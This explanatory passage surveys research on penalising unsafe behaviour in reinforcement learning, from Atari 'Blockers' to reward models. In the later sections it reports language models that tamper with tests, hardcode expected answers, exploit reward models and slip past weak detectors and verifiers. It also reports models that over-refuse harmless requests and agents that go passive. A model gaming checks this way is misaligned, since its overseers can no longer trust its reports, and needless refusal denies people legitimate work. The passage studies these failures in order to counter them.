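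For the robot at the glass, blocking would take away the reward for pressing but, like a penalty, would not show it the doorway.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Nobody can watch an agent through millions of steps, so a program eventually has to take over the blocking. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. Each blocked action earned the agent a penalty. Two of the researchers did this work.
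2. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch every known catastrophe, even if it sometimes blocked safe actions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 in each game.

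| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Blocking did not slow learning. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

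Other agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never fell to zero. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain afterwards, so its size was not the problem. In Pong, once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stopped experiencing the consequences of going there and gradually forgot to avoid it. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most likely action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

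A Blocker can fail when the reward favours the catastrophe, as it did in Road Runner. The player runs from a coyote, and an agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't intervene. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

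The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few labelling errors had a large effect because an agent that gains from a catastrophe will keep returning to any gap it finds in the Blocker.

### The cost of human oversight

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

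time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The untrained agent tried a catastrophic action about once every 166 observations, but after it had learned to avoid them, it tried one only about once every 100,000. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days, so a more careful agent makes it harder to train a reliable Blocker. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms, the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year to see all the ledges an agent could fall from.

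Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, kept the labelling to three to five hours by making catastrophes more common. They sometimes started the agent near an obstacle, and hid the penalty during the labelling phase so that the agent would not learn to stay away. These methods can be used in a simulator, but on a real road they would cause the accidents that oversight is meant to prevent.

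Xu and colleagues were mainly concerned that blocking can come too late. The Atari experiments included only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Xu and colleagues built two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck could stop in a single step in one version, but needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed in the other.

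Their method learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, it predicts the next several steps and checks each one with a learned Blocker. If it predicts a catastrophe, it plans a safer action. It had almost no catastrophes in either version, while Saunders and colleagues' method worked only for the puck that could stop at once. Predicting further ahead than the agent needs to stop added little safety, but predicting less far would miss the danger, so the engineer has to know roughly how long the agent takes to stop.

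### Asking about imagined behaviour

If a program can imagine what an agent might do, it can also ask people about dangerous behaviour before any of it happens. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, called their version of this idea ReQueST. It first learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next state, from recorded behaviour. It then invents four kinds of run for the user to judge:

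- runs on which several copies of the learned reward model disagree most;
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours;
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger;
- runs that differ most from those the user has already judged.

In ReQueST, the user labels each step of an imagined run as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns from these labels. The agent starts to act only when the user is satisfied. Gajcin and colleagues' method also shows people the highest-scoring runs, but only after the agent has carried them out. With ReQueST, a person could see an imagined robot pressing against the glass and correct the reward before the real robot touched anything.

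In a navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two methods that collected feedback only on real runs recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But training started far from the trap and testing started close to it, so those methods had little chance to learn about the trap, while ReQueST could generate imagined states anywhere on the map. A program gave all the feedback. The world model learned from random actions, which could be dangerous in a real environment.

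*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people for both exploration and feedback. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena as safely as they could, producing about 15,000 runs for the world model. People then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

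The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, including the contractors' own, than that of an ordinary agent penalized −1 per fall. Penalties of −5 and −10 stopped the ordinary agent from learning the task. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring. When the researchers removed the runs containing those falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, so the world model did not need examples of falls in its training data.

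Rahtz and colleagues had asked people to draw higher rewards when the agent was closer to an apple. Under that feedback, the best policy would have been to stand next to an apple forever, so they had to program a bonus of 100 for eating it.

The 160 hours of exploration far exceed the 4.5 hours of oversight in the Atari experiments. But an engineer can reuse the world model for other tasks in the same environment, and would then need only new judgements of imagined runs.

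### Side effects and the choice of question

Some harm, such as a household robot breaking a vase, is too minor to justify constant supervision. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) learn a penalty for such side effects and subtract it from the task reward, weighting both terms. In their experiments, the penalty is 0 for a harmless action, 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one.

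Breaking a vase on a carpet counts as mild and breaking one on a hard floor as severe. A person who only approves or disapproves of actions cannot express this difference, so the program treats every disapproved action as severe. Suppose going round the vase on the carpet costs 7 points of task reward, and both weights are 1. The robot should then accept the mild side effect, but it makes the detour because it expects a penalty of 10. Other kinds of feedback cause different errors:

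| Feedback | What the robot concludes | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person corrects an action | Every other action in that state is bad | It penalises harmless alternatives |
| The person picks the safer of two actions | The other action is bad | It penalises one action even when both are safe |
| The person demonstrates an action | Its own action is bad if it differs | It penalises a different but equally safe choice |

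Asking the person to state how severe a side effect is avoids the first problem but takes more effort. The program therefore chooses which kind of feedback f to request, by taking the one with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / [V(f) × C(f)] + √(log t / n(f))

Here ψ is the probability that the person will respond, C is the effort required, and V is the disagreement left between the learned model and the feedback after the last request of that kind. The final term raises the score of kinds of feedback the program has rarely used, where n is the number of times it has used that kind and t is the current round. Suppose approval has ψ = 0.9, C = 1 and V = 0.5, while correction has ψ = 0.6, C = 3 and V = 0.2. The first term is 1.8 for approval and 1.0 for correction, so the program asks for approval unless it has used correction much less often. The paper describes V as information gain and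 says the program maximises it, but the formula gives a higher score when V is small.

The program also groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions most. In four simulated settings, this let the robot learn to reduce side effects with relatively little feedback. However, the method assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, and that the probability that they will respond to each kind of request is known in advance.

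## Why penalised agents avoid too much or find another shortcut

Even a penalty that is large enough and arrives on time can fail to produce the behaviour people want. The robot may start to avoid the goal along with the glass, or find another way to collect the same misspecified reward.

### A penalty that covers the way out

Suppose the goal reward is 15 and a person presses "bad" whenever the robot leans on the glass. A program turns these complaints into a penalty, but all it knows about each step is how far from the goal the robot ended up. At the glass, that is two squares. The program therefore subtracts p from every step that ends within two squares of the goal. This includes the last three moves of the detour as well as every press, and it costs the detour

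(0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) × p ≈ 1.98p

| Penalty p | Pressing | Detour | Standing idle away from the glass | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8.86 | 0 | Press against the glass |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.87 | 0 | Take the detour |
| 5 | −40 | 8.86 − 9.88 = −1.02 | 0 | Stand idle |

If the penalty applied only to pressing, any p above 0.114 would make the detour the best policy. With the broad penalty, the detour is best only if p is between about 0.14 and 4.48. But a greedy robot that has only ever pressed won't leave the glass until p is above 1. An engineer who keeps raising the penalty until the robot moves can easily pass the upper limit, and at first this looks like success because the robot has stopped pressing.

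The mistake can also last. People stop complaining about the pressing, and because the robot never goes through the doorway, nobody can mark those moves as good.

### What decides how far a penalty spreads

No amount of feedback would have fixed the penalty in this example, because the program's only input was distance from the goal. The square just past the doorway and the square at the glass are both two squares from the goal, so they get the same penalty. If the program also had an input for whether the robot was touching the glass, it could separate the two squares, but only with the right examples. As long as every recorded run ends at the glass, distance and contact predict the complaints equally well. An approved run through the doorway would show that the complaints depend on contact.

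*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar problem on three benchmark tasks. Rewards learned from preferences had high test accuracy, yet agents trained on them behaved poorly, even with large amounts of preference data. One factor in the study was distractor features, which accompany the preferred behaviour but are not the reason for the preference. Testing on runs similar to the training data does not reveal that a reward relies on these features, because they predict the preferences there too.

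*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into the water ended the run with a penalty. The agent saw an image of the whole grid, and each run used one of four maps. After some early penalties, it gave low values to every square, safe or not, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the run timed out.

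The researchers then added each square's distance from the nearest water to the agent's input. The agent learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for squares three steps away, and it reached the goal. The image had already contained this information, but the agent had not learned to extract it.

Engineers usually can't supply such a distance by hand, so Mani and colleagues also trained a network on all of the agent's past experience to predict how many steps away harm was. In four simulated tasks, agents given this prediction learned faster and caused less harm during training than agents without it. The simulators supplied all the penalties, so the experiments do not show how well the network handles inconsistent human labels.

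The length of the labelled segments also matters. Chirra and colleagues' method makes the agent avoid a harmless corridor if it appears in 10 safe segments and 20 that end in a fall. If people label shorter segments, and 15 of those 20 passes through the corridor are now in segments that end before the fall, the estimated probability that the corridor is safe rises from 10/30 (0.33) to 25/30 (0.83), and the agent can use it again. Chirra and colleagues expect shorter segments and more data to reduce such errors, but only labelling every state separately is guaranteed to remove them.

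Language models can learn to avoid too much even without a numerical penalty. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines models that refuse harmless requests after safety training on harmful ones. A harmful request usually has harmless parts, such as a mention of an ordinary event or a plea for help, and the models had learned to refuse requests that contained only the harmless parts. When the researchers reworded these parts to look less like the training examples, the models refused less often.

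### Why an agent may stop acting

Even a precisely aimed penalty can make an agent passive if the agent has little else to learn from. Li and Shi (2026) call this the *inaction trap* in *RLVP*. They trained language-model agents with an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, like the one used for the key-and-hammer puzzles. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and receive penalties of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for forbidden actions. The average reward is −1, so the attempt without a penalty scores 1 above average and becomes more likely, even if the agent avoided the penalty by doing nothing. When Li and Shi trained agents on penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every run.

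They propose four rules for avoiding this:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for completing the task.
3. Pair each penalty with a reward for the action the agent should take instead.
4. Include a few demonstrations of that action early in training, and choose an action that is hard to fake.

The first rule is awkward for human feedback because people often object when progress stalls, as the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study did. A penalty for every step that brings the robot no closer to the goal would also apply to the first two moves of the detour. An agent that can end the run may do so early, as can also happen when a trainer gives only negative feedback.

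Li and Shi tested the full method on tasks that required real shell commands, with penalties for destructive ones. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, and the agents issued about 13 productive commands instead of 4, so they had not become passive. But they completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalties, so the test gives little evidence of how the penalties would affect a more capable agent. In simpler simulated tasks, agents trained with the full method had high success rates and almost no violations. Without the paired reward and the demonstrations, the results varied from run to run.

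### Removing one shortcut can leave another

A narrow penalty has the opposite weakness, because it leaves other shortcuts open. Suppose the penalty covers only the pane where the person saw the robot pressing, and another pane is one move away. Pressing there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8.86 for the detour, so the robot moves to the second pane. The penalty has changed where the robot presses but hasn't fixed the faulty reward for pressing. Preference-Based Reward Repair allows for this by collecting new comparisons after every round of training.

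Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add new penalties while a language model is still training. The model's main reward comes from a reward model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for bad habits in responses that scored above their group's average and describes them as possible penalties.
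2. The program discards any that an existing penalty already covers, and adds at most one new penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every response against the current list.
4. The program drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any more.

The reward is then

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The researchers tried this on clinical counselling, where the reward model had learned from psychologists' judgements, and on short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

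| Training | Counselling, best point | Counselling, end | Stories, best point | Stories, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the reward model was used alone, its scores kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The evolving penalties did not prevent such habits from starting. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty for them was added to the list. Common habits then became rarer but did not disappear. A habit that adds more than 0.5 to the reward model's score still increases the total reward after one penalty.

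These penalties can also be too broad. "Okay" is a problem only when it appears in most replies, but the checking model checks one reply and its conversation at a time, so it also penalises appropriate uses.

The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark responses, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize kept its lead with both.

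### Why retraining on known exploits was not enough

An engineer who has a list of exploits might prefer to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompt that triggered at least one, and taught the reward model to prefer the penalty-free replies. This added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000.

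When they trained a new counselling model on the retrained reward model, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. Most of the exploits were new, but a few old ones returned, such as asking several questions at once. Many of the original exploits had made replies longer, while the new ones included one-word replies such as "Night." The added comparisons may have made the reward model favour short replies too much, though the study did not test this.

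Retraining hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, which rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. It still got more than one in five wrong, and training pushes the model being trained toward any mistake that raises its reward. The new comparisons corrected errors that the first model had exploited, but included no examples of the errors the next one would exploit.

Dynalize can respond to a new exploit without restarting training, and it also improved results with the retrained reward model. But it can only penalise behaviour that has already appeared in the responses.

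### Penalising test tampering

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where a program can recognise cheating with certainty. A language model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. One 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating 96% of the time.

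They then retrained this model with a penalty p for tampering:

| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The model solves the puzzle and passes the test | 1 |
| The model passes the test by tampering | 1 − p |
| The model fails the test | 0 |

With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, cheating fell below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model also kept getting better at solving the puzzles. Written instructions not to tamper reduced cheating faster but did much more harm, and under the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles.

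Even the largest penalty left tampering with a reward of 0.25, more than the model got for failing honestly. Whether that encourages tampering depends on the average reward across the group of attempts. If one of eight attempts solves the puzzle and seven tamper, the average is 0.34, so tampering becomes less likely. If two tamper and six fail, the average is 0.06, and tampering becomes more likely. The penalty therefore works only if the model solves the puzzle often enough to raise the average above 0.25.

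Penalising one shortcut also reduced a related one on other coding tests, where the model cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its code. As the penalty increased, the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. However, the HumanEval share had been only 3% before any of this training. Another language model identified the cheating, and it agreed with human reviewers on 75–97% of cases.

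Removing the cheating examples from the initial training data worked better than any penalty. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

### When honest success is rare

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on harder coding problems, again with access to the tests. Both models tried to tamper at first, but this rarely earned any reward, so they switched to attempting the problems honestly. That seldom worked either, and after about 25 training steps they went back to tampering, using a different method that worked.

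When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to cheating sooner. With easier problems, one model never returned to it. A shortcut that seems to have disappeared may come back if the agent has no better alternative.

Wu and Tang also compared ways of applying a penalty. They measured how strongly a model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with shortcuts. If an attempt's match z was above its group's average, they either subtracted αz from its reward r or replaced r with

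r × (1 − α / (1 + e^−z))

With α = 2 and z = 1, subtraction lowers a successful cheat's reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for honest code that runs but fails the tests. Scaling lowers the cheat's reward to −1.6. If the honest code also has z = 1, subtraction lowers its reward to −1.5, while scaling lowers it only to −0.2.

The table shows how often the trained models cheated when they had access to the tests, and how many problems they solved without access.

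| Training | Phi-4-mini, cheating | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, cheating | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Scaled reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

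Raising α to 5 made the subtracted penalty less useful because it took too much reward from honest attempts. Even the best penalty did worse than denying the models access to the tests.

### What automatic penalties mean for human feedback

Automatic detectors supplied the penalties in all of these language-model experiments. In Countdown-Code, the model cannot cheat without changing a file, so comparing the files before and after each attempt catches every case. Training involved more than 100,000 attempts, which would take a person over 270 hours to check at ten seconds each. If the person caught one cheat in ten at random, a penalty of 0.75 would average 0.075 per cheat, and cheating would still earn about 93% of the reward for an honest solution.

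A more realistic job for people is to decide what counts as cheating and to check some of what the detector lets through. These checks matter because undetected cheating earns the full reward, so training can teach a model to evade a weak detector.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when an automatic check, or *verifier*, accepts some wrong answers. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so the reward can rise while fewer answers are correct. For example, if the share of answers that the verifier accepts rises from 60% to 90%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%, correct answers fall from 42% to 36% of the total.

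Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to tell whether an accepted answer is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and only one is correct. The rewards and updates are the same whichever it is, so a monitor that has only the record cannot identify the correct one. A rule that suppresses B removes an error if A is correct, but removes the correct answer if B is. Identifying the correct answer requires outside knowledge of the task or an *audit*, which establishes whether an accepted answer is correct.

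Even with audits, a correction meant for wrong answers can also make correct ones less likely, because both depend on the same network parameters. In a small test, lowering the probability of audited errors at first lowered the probability of correct answers too. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the verifier's acceptance rate grows. Then, if the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

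In a test of this, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a misleading hint that was right only for those two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

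Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was probably enough because copying the hint was so easy that even a small sample contained many examples. If an exploit appeared only once among a thousand accepted answers, auditing a quarter of them would miss it 75% of the time. The audits also have to be accurate. The rules of the digit task determine the right answer, but a counselling reply has no such answer to check against. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared scoring guide.
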